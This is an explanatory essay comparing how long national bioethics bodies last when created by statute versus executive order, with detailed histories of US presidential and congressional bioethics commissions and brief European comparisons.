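# Do national ethics bodies last longer when created by statute or by executive order?

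## National ethics bodies and the legal acts that create them

A national ethics body is a standing group that a government sets up to deal with moral questions in medicine and the life sciences, such as when doctors may withdraw life support or what researchers may do with a human embryo. Its members are typically doctors, lawyers and philosophers, with some people from outside these professions. *Taking stock of the availability and functions of National Ethics Committees worldwide* (Hummel, Adam and colleagues, 2021) counts 124 of these bodies in 100 countries, 44 per cent of them in Europe. Fifty deal with bioethics in general, 41 mainly review individual research projects, 12 write national policy for research, and 16 do more than one of these jobs. The count includes bodies that had closed, provided they were active in 2010 or later, and Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics, which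 is not a government body.

National ethics bodies vary greatly in how long they last. *Building the Next Bioethics Commission* (Capron, 2017) contrasts France, which has had the same committee since 1983, with the United States, which went through seven between 1974 and 2016. A common explanation for such differences is that a statute protects a body while an executive order does not.

### Advising and licensing

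An advisory body, such as the German Ethics Council, can only publish reports and recommendations. Under the Ethics Council Act (German Ethics Council, 2007), twenty-six members from fields such as medicine, theology, philosophy and law study ethical questions in the life sciences, write opinions for parliament and government, and hold at least one public event a year. They choose their own topics or take requests from the government or the Bundestag, the directly elected chamber of parliament. Nobody has to follow an opinion, and the act does not require parliament or government to answer one. In its first ten years the council published 24 opinions, on subjects from genetic testing of embryos to big data.

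Nobody has to follow such a body's advice. Capron argues that persuasion is a commission's only true power, and that it has several uses. A commission can settle a question on which experts already largely agree, work out a position on one where they do not, or relieve a politician of an awkward subject. Dyck Brian and Cook‐Deegan (2017), in *What's the Use?*, add that deliberation gives policy-makers time while tempers cool. Most of these uses depend on somebody in office wanting the advice, or at least the delay.

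Unlike an advisory council, a licensing body has the power to decide who may lawfully carry on an activity. Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) holds this power over fertility clinics and research on human embryos. It is an arm's length body, meaning a public body that works at some distance from ministers, and according to its *About us* it regulates more than 75,000 cycles of fertility treatment a year. The HFEA's *How we regulate* says that inspectors visit a clinic before it gets a licence and at least every two years afterwards. A committee then reads their findings and can grant a licence for up to four years, attach conditions to it, suspend it or revoke it. If a licensing body stops meeting, clinics whose licences run out have no lawful way to carry on until parliament changes the law or somebody else takes over the job, whereas an advisory council that stops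 meeting just stops giving opinions.

### What it takes to undo each legal act

A body's legal basis is separate from its powers. A statutory body is a public body whose existence and duties are set out in an act of the legislature. An executive-created body is based only on an order or decree from a president, chancellor, cabinet or minister. The German council and the HFEA are both statutory, though the first advises and the second licenses. The American bioethics commissions since 1994 have been advisory and executive-created. It is hard to create a licensing body by executive action, because a government generally needs a law before it can forbid people to work without a licence. This complicates any comparison, because if statutory bodies turn out to last longer, part of the reason may be that they include all the licensing bodies.

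An executive order is the easiest of these acts to reverse. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) explains that each American president is generally free to amend or repeal the orders of earlier ones. It gives the example of a 1992 order by President George H. W. Bush that required federal contractors to tell their employees that they need not join a union. President Clinton revoked the requirement in 1993, President George W. Bush restored it in 2001, and President Obama revoked it again in 2009. A later president can generally abolish an ethics commission created by executive order in the same way.

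A president can also order many committees closed at once. In February 1993 President Clinton told every department to close at least a third of its advisory committees by the end of the fiscal year. The order, which the U.S. Code (2022) reprints, exempted committees that a statute required. For those, department heads could only prepare a recommendation for Congress.

Departmental charters rank below statutes and executive orders. The head of an American agency can set up an advisory committee by filing a charter, which states the committee's purpose, expected cost and likely duration, along with a written finding that the committee is essential to the agency's business. Under the rules in the eCFR's *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), the same official can end the committee early by deciding that it has finished its work or is no longer carrying it out. The former Department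 of Health, Education, and Welfare had an ethics board that answered to its secretary in this way, and the Institute of Medicine's *Society's Choices* (1995) lists the secretary as the board's sponsor and appointing authority. In countries with cabinet government, the nearest equivalent to an executive order is a cabinet decree, which a later cabinet can withdraw. Germany's first national ethics council was created by cabinet decree in 2001.

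Executive-created bodies can also end without anyone signing an order. The Federal Advisory Committee Act, a 1972 law governing outside advice to the American executive, limits these committees to advising and leaves decisions to officials (U.S. Code, 2024). It also ends each committee after two years unless the president or the responsible official renews it. Renewal is often routine. In September 2023 President Biden continued 37 committees with one order, and similar orders go back to January 1975. But a president who dislikes a committee can let it expire.

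France has a softer version of the rule. Under the *Code des relations entre le public et l'administration* (Légifrance, 2015), the government may create an advisory commission by decree for at most five years, unless a law provides for the commission. It must first study whether an existing commission could do the work. A ministerial answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, traces the five-year limit to a decree of June 2006.

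Undoing a statute normally takes another statute. A government must win a vote in the legislature, usually in both chambers if there are two. In the United States, it also needs the president's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. This can take years even for a government with a majority. British ministers announced in August 2010 that they would abolish the Audit Commission, a statutory body that oversaw the auditing of local government. *How to abolish a public body* (Dalton, Amos and Gill, 2023) reports that parliament passed the necessary act in 2014 and the commission closed in March 2015. Between 2010 and 2022, the number of British advisory bodies at arm's length from ministers fell from 500 to just over 100. The paper attributes this to such bodies being relatively easy to abolish or to turn into committees inside a department. The fall therefore includes some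 bodies that were relabelled rather than closed.

Britain also has a shorter procedure for abolishing statutory bodies. Under the *Public Bodies Act 2011*, a minister may abolish any body listed in the act by order, without a new bill, after consultation and with the approval of both houses. The UK government's *Post Legislative Scrutiny of Public Bodies Act 2011* describes the procedure. The power covers only listed bodies with a statutory basis, and any entry that parliament adds later lapses after five years, according to the UK government's *Using the Public Bodies Act 2011*.

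Statutory bodies can still be closed or expire. In the United States, Congress may require a committee or only authorise one. If it only authorises one, the agency head decides whether to create the committee and can close it. The two-year limit also applies to committees that Congress created, unless the law provides for a different duration. An act can also carry a sunset clause, which ends a body or a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, though the German act has no such clause.

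A body that depends on appropriations, which are the legislature's grants of funds for a set period, needs a new vote for each period. In a legislature whose two chambers have equal power over the budget, both must agree to repeal the founding act, but either can block the body's funding. The German act requires the federation to bear the council's costs but does not specify an amount.

### Three senses of lasting

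In the simplest sense, a body lasts as long as it exists in law, which is until somebody repeals the act or revokes the order that created it, or an end date passes. A body can exist in law with no members, money or meetings, in which case it is dormant. American rules allow for this. A committee created by Congress must file a new charter every two years, and until it does, it may do nothing except prepare the charter. Work can also continue after a body is legally closed. Dalton and colleagues mention British border guards who, over twenty years, worked for four successive organisations under four names while doing largely the same job.

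A national ethics committee can exist without doing much work. *A survey of national ethics and bioethics committees* (Köhler, Reis and Saxena, 2020) collected answers from 87 committees in 84 countries in early 2018. Of these, 21 had made no ethics recommendation to their government in 2017, and the median committee had published two reports, opinions or recommendations. Only 12 of the 77 that answered a question on staffing had as many staff as they needed. A few of the committees that made no recommendation may have been busy reviewing research projects, which some countries treat as a national committee's main job. But about 40 per cent of the committees approached did not take part, and a committee without staff or meetings is unlikely to fill in a questionnaire, so the true share of inactive committees could well be higher.

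The third sense is keeping independence and influence. Only 35 of the 87 committees had no concerns about their independence. Governments helped appoint the members of 61, and 15 worked under direct government oversight. Independence is of little use without influence, and an independent body may have little influence. According to Schwartz (2017), in *A Broader Bioethics*, the government paid for the American commissions and often suggested topics, but largely left the members to reach their own conclusions. Schwartz finds a strong case that the commissions were independent, but also finds that officials fairly often ignored or rejected their recommendations.

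An ethics body's influence is also hard to judge from a single decision. When an expert panel of the National Institutes of Health recommended in 1994 that scientists be allowed to create embryos for research under certain conditions, President Clinton rejected that recommendation within hours. Dyck Brian and Cook‐Deegan point out that he adopted many of the panel's other recommendations, and found the report useful because it let him take a position to the right of it.

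A statute that secures the first kind of lasting may do nothing for the other two. A dormant statutory council and a busy commission that closes after eight years have each failed in one sense, but a record of founding and closing dates would show only the commission's failure. A fair comparison of legal forms therefore has to track all three kinds of lasting.

### The claim under test

Köhler and colleagues think, based on European models, that committees with a legal foundation are more likely to last, because the legal process implies at least some support from the public. This is a milder version of the claim that statutory bodies survive changes of government and executive-created ones do not. Their survey cannot settle the question, because it reached committees at a single moment and so has no data on those that had already closed. Of the 87 committees, 46 were created by a legal act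 and 41 by the government, but the article does not compare how long the two groups lasted, and "legal act" is a broader term than statute in many countries.

Capron recommends much the same design for the United States, but for different reasons. Congress would create the next commission and the president would appoint its members, so that both branches have a stake in its work. The commission would have no fixed end date, and its members would serve limited, staggered terms.

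Ethics bodies created by statute might last longer for any of three reasons. Repeal is slow and difficult, legislators may protect what they have created, or the statute may have little effect itself and only indicate that the body had public support from the start. If the difficulty of repeal protects these bodies, they should survive even when the government wants them gone and the public has forgotten them. If public support protects them, a statute that passed with little public interest should offer much less protection.

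The answer matters for a newer kind of ethics body, one concerned with digital minds. These are computer systems that have, or might have, experiences or interests that matter morally. Whether any exist is disputed. A government that wanted standing advice on how to treat such systems, or wanted to license work on them, would have to choose a legal form that could survive later governments that considered the subject unimportant or absurd. If a statute itself protects a body, the founders might do well to wait years for one. If bodies created by statute last longer mostly because they already had public support, the founders could lose little by starting early with an executive order.

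## How US presidential bioethics commissions expire

Congress created the first American bioethics commissions, but since the mid-1990s presidents have created them by executive order. Clinton founded the National Bioethics Advisory Commission in 1995, George W. Bush the President's Council on Bioethics in 2001, and Obama the Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues in 2009. (Clinton also appointed a committee in 1994 for a single inquiry into Cold War radiation experiments, and it closed after reporting.) All three general commissions legally expired in the first year of a president from the other party. On its face, this is good evidence that an ethics body created by executive order cannot survive a change of government.

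### From the order to the end date

A commission begins when the president signs an order that sets its task, size and end date. Clinton's order, published in the Federal Register as *Protection of Human Research Subjects and Creation of National Bioethics Advisory Commission* (1995), provided for up to fifteen members, all appointed by the president, and set the commission to expire after two years unless extended before then.

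The host department then files a charter. In March 2010, about four months after Obama signed his order, the Department of Health and Human Services announced that it had filed one for his commission with committees of Congress and the General Services Administration, which oversees federal advisory committees. The charter of Clinton's National Bioethics Advisory Commission put its running costs at $3 million a year. The commission was to send its reports first to the National Science and Technology Council, which the president chairs, and then to Congress.

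Finding members can use up much of the first two years. Clinton signed his order on 3 October 1995, but the commission first met a year later, on 4 October 1996, according to the White House. He had told federal agencies to review how they protected research subjects and report to the commission within 120 days, a deadline that passed about eight months before it met. Obama was quicker and presented his panel in April 2010.

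None of the three commissions had its own appropriation. The Department of Health and Human Services funded them from its budget, to the extent that Congress had provided money for this. Under the Bush and Obama orders, the department's secretary also appointed the executive director after consulting the chair. Even a commission whose members spoke freely therefore depended on a member of the president's cabinet for its staff and funds.

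These orders use the two-year limit in the Federal Advisory Committee Act. Under the wording in the U.S. Code, a president can renew a committee only before its term runs out. Each renewal requires a new charter and adds at most two years, but there is no limit on the number of renewals.

Since 1985 presidents have signed a general renewal order in September of every odd-numbered year. New presidents take office in January of an odd-numbered year, so about eight months later they must decide which of their predecessor's committees to keep. A president can renew a committee early, as Clinton did with his bioethics commission in 1997, but a successor can still revoke the renewal.

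### Clinton's commission runs out

Clinton wanted advice mainly on the ethics of research. The commission's first priorities were the rights of people in experiments and the handling of genetic information, including the patenting of human genes. It could take requests from the National Science and Technology Council and suggestions from Congress and the public, but it needed the council's approval to study topics it chose itself.

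After scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997, Clinton gave the commission its best-known assignment, which was to consider the cloning of human beings. The commission delivered its report on 9 June, and Clinton sent Congress a draft bill based on its main recommendations the same day. He had extended the commission to October 1999 while it was still studying cloning, through an executive order titled *Further Amendment to Executive Order 12975* (1997).

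Clinton's last extension ran to 3 October 2001, more than eight months after he left office. The order, *Amendment to Executive Order 12975, as Amended, National Bioethics Advisory Commission* (Federal Register, 1999), also required a balanced membership of up to eighteen people from outside government, about half of them scientists, with at least three from the general public. These membership rules did not protect the commission from a president who did not want to keep it.

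By March 2001, members and staff of the National Bioethics Advisory Commission (NBAC) had heard nothing from the Bush White House about its future, according to BioCentury's *NBAC in hurry-up mode* (2001). BioCentury thought an extension would be a surprise. The commission had recommended federal funding both for deriving stem cells from embryos and for research with them, which went further than even Clinton would accept. Conservative religious groups also disliked academic bioethicists in general.

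Bush let the National Bioethics Advisory Commission expire without announcing its closure. On 28 September 2001 he renewed fourteen committees in the White House's *Continuance of Federal Advisory Committees* (2001), but not the bioethics commission. The omission alone proves little, since Clinton had always renewed the commission by separate order. But Bush issued no such order, and the commission's archived website records that its charter expired on 3 October. The commission published two reports that year, on clinical trials in developing countries and on the protection of research participants. Bush revoked Clinton's founding order two years later, in the Federal Register's *Continuance of Certain Federal Advisory Committees* (2003), along with the orders for other committees that had ended or finished their work.

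### Bush's council and its early dismissal

Eight weeks after Clinton's commission expired, Bush replaced it with a different kind of body. *Executive Order 13237* (Federal Register, 2001), issued on 28 November 2001, directed the new council to undertake "fundamental inquiry into the human and moral significance" of new science and to provide a forum for national discussion of it. The council was to set out competing moral positions in full and did not have to agree on one.

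Capron connects this approach with Leon Kass, the council's first chair, and notes that every other American commission had pushed hard for consensus. The council published reports on cloning and stem cells, as well as an anthology, *Being Human*. Cohen and Levin (2012), who had both worked on the council's staff, defend its design in *Nothing to See Here*. They recall that its members often disagreed and that Bush wanted the country's bioethics debates to be louder and better, not hidden.

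Capron doubts that a commission has to choose between presenting every side and reaching a conclusion, because a good report can do both. He saw this happen on the President's Commission of the early 1980s. Some members at first believed that doctors must never withdraw life support. They changed their minds after starting from a point everyone agreed on, that patients may refuse treatment that would not achieve anything they value.

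Bush renewed the council in 2003 and 2005, and Edmund Pellegrino succeeded Kass as chair in 2005. In September 2007, *Executive Order 13446* (White House, 2007) extended the council to 30 September 2009, again eight months into the next presidency. Pellegrino and Davis (2009) report in *President's Council on Bioethics* that they were advised during the transition to assume the council could run until that date.

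In March 2009 Obama lifted Bush's restrictions on federal money for embryonic stem cell research. Ten of the eighteen members of Bush's bioethics council objected in a statement that the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, published on its blog. They complained that Obama had described Bush's policy as a ban, according to Scientific American's *Bush bioethics advisors take potshot at Obama stem cell platform*. They said Bush had been the first to fund such research, though only on cell lines that already existed in August 2001. Tom Murray, the Hastings Center's president and a former member of Clinton's bioethics commission, expected Obama to dissolve the council or let it lapse.

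The members of the President's Council on Bioethics received dismissal letters dated 10 June 2009, and their service ended the next day. They had planned to meet for the last time on 25 and 26 June to approve a report on organ transplantation and a paper on health care reform. A White House spokesman said the council was "a philosophically leaning advisory group" that preferred discussion to consensus, and that Obama would appoint a commission to offer practical policy options. Robert George, a council member, told the Catholic News Agency (2009) that he did not believe Obama wanted a more practical body.

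Pellegrino and Davis mention two other theories, that the White House was retaliating for the stem cell statement or that it wanted to stop the health care paper. They say the reasons are unknown and note that the paper might have helped Obama's case for universal coverage. They accept that members served at the president's pleasure, so he owed them no explanation. The dismissal shortened the council's term by less than four months.

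The council formally existed until the end of September. Obama then signed *Continuance of Certain Federal Advisory Committees* (2009), which renewed every committee on Bush's 2007 list of sixteen except the council.

### Obama's commission stops before the election

Obama signed his own order, *Executive Order 13521* (Federal Register, 2009), on 24 November 2009. He asked the new commission for policies and practices that would keep research, health care and new technology ethically responsible, and for recommendations on law and regulation. Alta Charo, a law professor quoted in the University of Wisconsin's *Obama Plans to Replace Bush's Bioethics Panel*, had compared much of the Bush council's work to that of "a public debating society". She wanted the new commission to help the government make ethically defensible policy.

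Obama also brought the commission closer to the administration. It had up to thirteen unpaid members, at least one of whom had to come from the executive branch, which earlier charters had mostly ruled out. He chose a political scientist, Amy Gutmann, as chair. Scientific American's *Panel to take broad view of bioethics* describes a wider remit than that of the Bush council, which focused on stem cells, cloning and abortion. The commission reported on synthetic biology, brain research, Ebola, and experiments in the 1940s in which American researchers exposed Guatemalans to sexually transmitted diseases.

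The two mandates differed, but they overlapped. Bush's council could also explore "specific ethical and policy questions", and Obama's commission had instructions to examine diverse perspectives. Still, an incoming president who wanted one kind of body had a legitimate reason to replace the other, regardless of who its members were.

Obama first renewed his commission on 23 November 2011, one day before it would have expired (Federal Register, *Continuance of Certain Federal Advisory Committees*, 2011). He renewed it again in 2013 and 2015, and the 2015 order extended it until 30 September 2017 (Federal Register, 2015).

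The commission held its final meeting at the end of August 2016, more than two months before Donald Trump was elected. Klugman, in *Dear Mr. President*, dates its end to January 2017 and describes staff still archiving papers and closing the office after Trump took over. In the White House's *Executive Order 13811* (2017), Trump renewed 32 committees but left out the commission, so it expired the next day, thirteen months after its last meeting.

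| Body | Order signed | Renewed in | Work ended | Expired in law | Legal lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Bioethics Advisory Commission | 3 October 1995 | 1997, 1999 | By 3 October 2001 | 3 October 2001 | 6 years |
| President's Council on Bioethics | 28 November 2001 | 2003, 2005, 2007 | 11 June 2009 | 30 September 2009 | 7 years 10 months |
| Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues | 24 November 2009 | 2011, 2013, 2015 | End of August 2016 | 30 September 2017 | 7 years 10 months |

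Bush's and Obama's bioethics bodies legally existed for almost exactly the same length of time. Each president signed the founding order in November of his first year, renewed it three times and left office after two terms. Each successor then let the last renewal expire.

### No commission since 2017

Trump did not replace Obama's bioethics commission in his first term. Klugman, who had urged him to, suspected that Trump was not interested in bioethics, and also noted that he did not yet have a science adviser.

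In February 2022 the presidents of the National Academy of Sciences and the National Academy of Medicine asked the Biden White House for a new commission. In their letter, they noted that the government had made important decisions during the pandemic without one (National Academies, 2022). *Recommending a New Presidential Bioethics Commission*, a white paper by Wolf, Charo and colleagues sent with the letter, proposes work on vaccine research, the allocation of scarce treatments, climate change and the use of AI in medicine. A conversation with a senior official in the White House science office had prompted the idea.

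The academies wanted Biden to act by executive order, and the white paper recommends the three earlier orders as a template. Capron co-wrote the paper, although he had argued in 2017 that Congress should create the next commission. An order was presumably the most anyone could hope for soon. But a commission based on that template would have needed renewal under the two-year rule, like the earlier ones. If Biden had signed the order in 2022 and renewed it once, his successor would have decided whether to renew it again.

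Biden did not create a bioethics commission, and his general renewal order of September 2023 included no bioethics body. As Trump prepared to return to office, Joseph Meaney made a new appeal for one in the National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Bring Back the President's Council on Bioethics*. Supporters of a new commission disagree about what it should be. Meaney cites the academies' request with approval, but he wants a council on Bush's model and accuses Obama's commission of largely rubber-stamping the president's decisions.

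The renewal list that Trump signed in September 2025, printed in the Federal Register (2025), again includes no bioethics commission. A body founded since then would not appear there, but none seems to have been announced by early December 2026. The gap has lasted more than nine years. The country went longer without a working general commission from 1983 to 1996, when the only attempt at one was a congressional committee that never issued a report.

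### Did the change of party end them?

In all three cases the party changed along with the president, so the effects of the two changes cannot be separated. Every new president since 1993 has followed one from the other party, so none has yet inherited a bioethics commission from a predecessor of the same party. The renewal calendar makes the cause even harder to identify, because every inherited committee comes up for renewal in a new president's first year, whether or not anyone objects to it.

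Other committees survived the same presidential transitions. In 2025 Trump renewed two that are based on orders from 1964, the Committee for the Preservation of the White House and the President's Commission on White House Fellowships. He also renewed the Presidential Advisory Council on HIV/AIDS, which Clinton created a few months before his bioethics commission, and the advisory committees for two national monuments that Biden had proclaimed six days before leaving office. Renewal proves only that a committee exists in law, but the bioethics commissions were not renewed in these transitions.

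The share of committees lost varied widely between transitions. Obama dropped one of sixteen in 2009. About a quarter of the forty or so that he renewed in 2015 were missing from Trump's list in 2017, and about half of Biden's 37 were missing in 2025. A change of party does seem to put executive-created committees at risk, but it doesn't explain why Obama dropped the bioethics committee when he kept almost all the others.

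Disagreement over stem cell research is a large part of why these commissions expire. In 2001 and 2009, the incoming president inherited a commission whose members had taken the opposing side on research with human embryos, an issue that divides the parties. A similar disagreement may have ended an ethics board at the National Institutes of Health that reviewed research with fetal tissue from abortions. According to Meaney, the government set up the board in 2019, under Trump, and disbanded it in 2021, under Biden. Obama's commission does not fit this pattern, because it had stopped meeting before anyone knew who the next president would be, and there is no sign that Trump objected to its reports.

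The bodies may also have ended because presidents designed them to. Each president chose all the members and wrote a mandate to suit his own idea of what bioethics advice was for, and Bush and Obama directed their bodies to advise the president personally. Pellegrino and Davis seem to have assumed that the council would not last beyond September 2009. Each of the three presidents' last renewals ran past the end of his own term, but renewals come in two-year blocks, so this is weak evidence that he hoped his successor would keep the body.

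Science advice has worked in much the same way. The current President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology rests on Trump's executive order. He established it and appointed its first members, according to the White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026). Bush, Obama and Biden each had a council of the same name under their own executive orders. Because new councils have kept appearing, people don't generally see this turnover as the repeated abolition of science advice.

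Until 2009, bioethics commissions followed the same pattern. Bush replaced Clinton's commission within two months, and Obama replaced Bush's council within half a year of dismissing its members. It is harder to explain why no one replaced Obama's commission after 2017. Party explains little, since a Republican and a Democrat both declined to. Indifference is more likely the reason, and under the two-year rule it can end a commission as surely as hostility can. Under a statute with no end date, the commission would have continued to exist even if a president gave bioethics no thought, though it might not have had members or money.

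## How US commissions created by Congress ended

Congress created three national bioethics bodies between 1974 and 1985, and none of them lasted as long as any of the three general presidential commissions that came later. All three ended without Congress repealing the acts that created them. In 1992 three senators asked the Office of Technology Assessment, a congressional research agency, what had worked in these bodies and what had not. Its 1993 report, *Biomedical Ethics in U.S. Public Policy*, also covers the Ethics Advisory Board, which a government department set up under its own regulations.

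| Body | Legal basis | Years | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Commission | Act of 1974 | 1974–1978 | Sunset clause |
| President's Commission | Act of 1978 | 1978–1983 | Sunset clause |
| Ethics Advisory Board | Departmental regulations and charter | 1978–1980 | The department closed it and never renewed it |
| Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee | Act of 1985 | 1985–1989 | Deadlocked appointments and withheld money |

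### The National Commission and its deadline

In 1972 newspapers revealed that the US Public Health Service had spent forty years observing about 400 black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, without treating them properly. Officials denied the men penicillin long after it became the preferred drug in 1945, and told draft boards not to induct them because the army would have treated them. The secretary of the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare appointed a panel on the study, but Congress wanted a broader inquiry that would report to legislators too. Capron infers that legislators did not trust the department to handle the problem internally.

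Congress passed the *National Research Act* (1974), which set up the National Commission to work out how to protect people who take part in biomedical and behavioural research. According to the Hastings Center, the original proposal was for a permanent body, but the act contained a sunset clause. The commission had 24 months after its members took office, plus up to 90 days to submit a final report, and would cease to exist 30 days after that report. Congress later added a year, Gray (1995) writes in *Bioethics Commissions*. Gray had worked on the commission's staff and later consulted for its successor.

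The act also barred the department from funding research on living fetuses, except to help a fetus survive, until the commission had made recommendations on the subject, which it had four months to do. The secretary then had 60 days to publish each of the commission's recommendations and invite comments. Within 180 days of publication, he had to act on the recommendation or publish his reasons for refusing.

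The commission issued its report on fetal research in May 1975, and by July the department had turned it into regulations. The department's own draft rules had caused an outcry a year or two earlier, although they were similar to the commission's recommendations. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) concludes that on politically sensitive subjects, who makes a recommendation sometimes matters more than its content.

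The commission had no appropriation of its own and received about $5 million from the department over its lifetime. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, administered the commission and chose an NIH official as its executive director. Within months the members decided that he could not serve both NIH and a commission examining NIH's research, and asked him to resign. Gray thinks this established that the members controlled the commission.

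The commission closed under its sunset clause in 1978, after issuing ten reports. Among them was the Belmont Report, which sets out basic ethical principles for research on people. By then the commission had covered the subjects Congress had assigned to it and largely finished its job. But once it was gone, nobody was there to insist that the department respond, so the department stopped taking that duty seriously. The department proposed rules on research with people in mental institutions but never made them final, which OTA calls a violation of the law. The rules on fetuses, prisoners and children were still in force in 1993.

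The 1974 act also provided for a permanent successor, a national advisory council on research subjects, to start in July 1976. The secretary would chair it, and seven to fifteen other members would serve four-year terms. The act exempted the council from the two-year limit in the Federal Advisory Committee Act. It had the strongest legal protection of all these bodies, but it seems never to have had any members. A departmental charter from December 1976 refers to their appointment as still to come, and in 1978 Congress gave the council's oversight duties to a new commission.

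### A commission that survived a change of party

The new commission, the President's Commission, was independent of the departments and could study medical practice as well as research. The president appointed its eleven members to staggered four-year terms. Congress set an end date of 31 December 1982 instead of the usual two-year limit (U.S. Code, *Authorization of appropriations; termination of Commission*, 1999). President Carter's first appointees took office in July 1979 and first met in January 1980, fourteen months after the act passed.

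The President's Commission had not yet published a report when Ronald Reagan, a Republican, succeeded Carter, a Democrat, in January 1981. If an executive order had created the commission, Reagan could have revoked the order or let it lapse. But the statute gave the commission almost two more years, so it could continue without any action from him.

He could, however, change its members as their terms ran out. Dates in the Institute of Medicine's *Past Commissions and Advisory Boards* (1995) show that four new members joined in February and March 1982 and four more in August. That put Reagan's appointees in eight of the eleven seats, though Carter's chairman, the lawyer Morris Abram, stayed to the end. (Gray's chapter dates the replacements to 1992, an obvious misprint, since the commission closed in 1983.)

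Gray counts 21 people who served in the commission's eleven seats. In Gray's account, the commission was less cohesive than its predecessor, and its staff did much of the intellectual work. Capron, who was the executive director, accepts that turnover can disrupt reports in progress but also sees benefits. New members tied the commission to the administration in office, and they tested whether its draft reports could persuade people who had not helped write them.

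All ten of the commission's main reports appeared under Reagan. One of the last, on decisions to forgo life-sustaining treatment, came out in 1983, when his appointees held most of the seats. Gray found 36 citations of it in court cases up to 1993, including three in the Supreme Court. No other report by either commission had nearly as many. The staff had begun many of the reports before the new members arrived, but a hostile majority could presumably have stopped the work.

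The President's Commission is the best American evidence that a statute can help an ethics body survive a change of party, but it is a single case, and some conditions were favourable. Reagan could gain influence over the commission without closing it, and it did not study abortion itself, though it studied almost every other contested subject in bioethics. Its budget had to pass through the White House budget office and Congress, either of which could have threatened its independence, but Gray reports that this never became a problem. OTA doubts that the commission would have escaped political interference if it had been part of the health department.

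Congress also let the commission require agencies to respond to its recommendations. The deadlines were the same as in the 1974 act, but the requirement covered every federal agency. Capron considers this power weaker than it looked. If an agency missed the deadline, the commission could only hope that Congress would object, and after the commission closed, nobody was left to follow up.

The commission seldom tested this power, because it deliberately made few specific recommendations. In 1981 it recommended that all federal agencies adopt one set of rules for research on people. The agencies agreed, but they did not issue the rules until 1991, eight years after the commission closed. They never acted on its report about compensating people injured in research.

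Congress extended the end date by three months, and the commission expired on 31 March 1983. The act authorised $5 million a year and the commission spent less than $4 million in total, so lack of money does not explain its end. The commission recommended a similar successor, and members of Congress soon took up the idea, but creating one took another two years. The 2021 edition of the U.S. Code omits the sections on the commission because the commission's term has ended.

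### A required board that did not exist

Congress did not create the Ethics Advisory Board, but the bodies it did create shaped the board's history. Regulations published in August 1975 required the secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare to establish one or more such boards. The National Commission then recommended a continuing body, and the department was required to respond by accepting the recommendation or publishing its objections. It accepted, and the board began work in 1978.

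The board's work was mostly advisory, but the department could not legally fund any research involving human in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which an egg is fertilised outside the body, until the board had reviewed the proposal and advised whether it was ethically acceptable. Privately funded research was not affected. In 1979 the board set out conditions under which the government could support IVF research. According to Capron, neither the secretary who received these conclusions nor any of her successors acted on them.

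At first the board seemed to be growing. Its December 1976 charter included estimates of $50,000 a year in running costs and a staff of two, while its January 1979 charter provided for $1 million, a staff of ten and up to ten meetings a year. But in 1980, while Carter was still president and before the 1979 charter had expired, the department closed the board at the direction of the White House science office.

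OTA attributes the closure partly to confusion between the board and the new President's Commission, which Congress had created by statute. The board could review individual research proposals as they arose, while the commission debated broad questions. Policy-makers missed this difference, and Congress persuaded the department to divert the board's money to the commission. The commission later found other funds, but the board was not revived.

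The department left the regulations in place, so it was breaking its own rule by not having a board and could not fund IVF research without one. NIH estimated that researchers held back more than 100 grant applications between 1980 and 1987. They knew that a proposal could pass scientific review and still get no money, because no board existed to review its ethics.

In 1988, after an OTA report on infertility drew attention to the problem, the department promised to restore the board and published a draft charter that gave it 21 members. Nearly 200 people signed comments, and a clear majority were in favour. Officials revised the charter, but nobody signed it before Reagan left office, and the board did not return under George H. W. Bush. It was still dormant when OTA reported in June 1993, thirteen years after the department closed it.

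The lack of a board also affected research with fetal tissue. In 1987 NIH asked the department to review a plan to transplant fetal brain cells into a patient with Parkinson's disease. The department had no board to consult, as Fletcher (1992) describes in *Abortion Politics, Science, and Research Ethics*. An assistant secretary withheld approval in March 1988 and asked NIH to convene a temporary panel. The panel approved such research by a large majority, but in November 1989 the department's next secretary extended the ban indefinitely.

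Fletcher, who opposed the ban, cites an official who said the word "indefinitely" was used because a permanent ban would have required a formal rule and public comment, and would have been easier to challenge in court. President Clinton lifted the ban in January 1993.

The board's history suggests that a body is not always safer when other people need its permission. Without the board, applicants could not get funding, and officials who disliked embryo research had, in effect, a funding ban they did not have to defend. The 1974 act had also blocked research until an ethics body reported, but Congress had set deadlines for appointing the members and for their first report. The IVF rule set no deadline and provided no other way to get approval if the board did not exist.

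Congress took the opposite approach in the National Institutes of Health Revitalization Act of 1993. As OTA describes the legislation, the secretary would have to convene an ethics board before refusing on ethical grounds to fund a project that had passed scientific review. The board would have 180 days to report. If most of its members favoured the research, the secretary would have to fund it unless their recommendation was "arbitrary and capricious". If the secretary didn't appoint a board, research could continue instead of being stopped.

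### Deadlock in the Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee

In 1985 Congress tried to keep an ethics body under its own control. It created a Biomedical Ethics Board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, to oversee a Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee of fourteen outside members. The committee was to make ongoing reports to Congress, starting with human genetic engineering, research on fetuses, and the feeding of dying patients.

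Congressional leaders took nearly a year to appoint the board, and the board took almost two and a half more years to appoint the committee. Hostetler reports in *Split on Abortion Delays Bioethics Panel* that each candidate needed eight of the twelve votes, so neither party could choose anyone alone and any five members could block a candidate. The board filled the twelve expert seats, but then disagreed over abortion and left the two seats for ordinary citizens empty for months.

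The committee first met in September 1988, less than a week before it was due to expire. It continued for another year but met only once more, in February 1989. Under the act, the board's chair alternated between the House and the Senate with each new Congress, and in 1989 it was the Senate's turn. The senators split over abortion and could not choose a chair.

Because of its finances, the committee could not survive the deadlock. Congress had authorised $12 million over five years, but an authorisation permits later spending without providing the money. The committee had planned for twelve staff but had only two. Its proposed budget was cut, and it could spend money only if all its seats were filled. One seat was vacant, and the board that had to fill it was deadlocked. The committee expired in September 1989 (Capron dates its end to 1990) without issuing a report.

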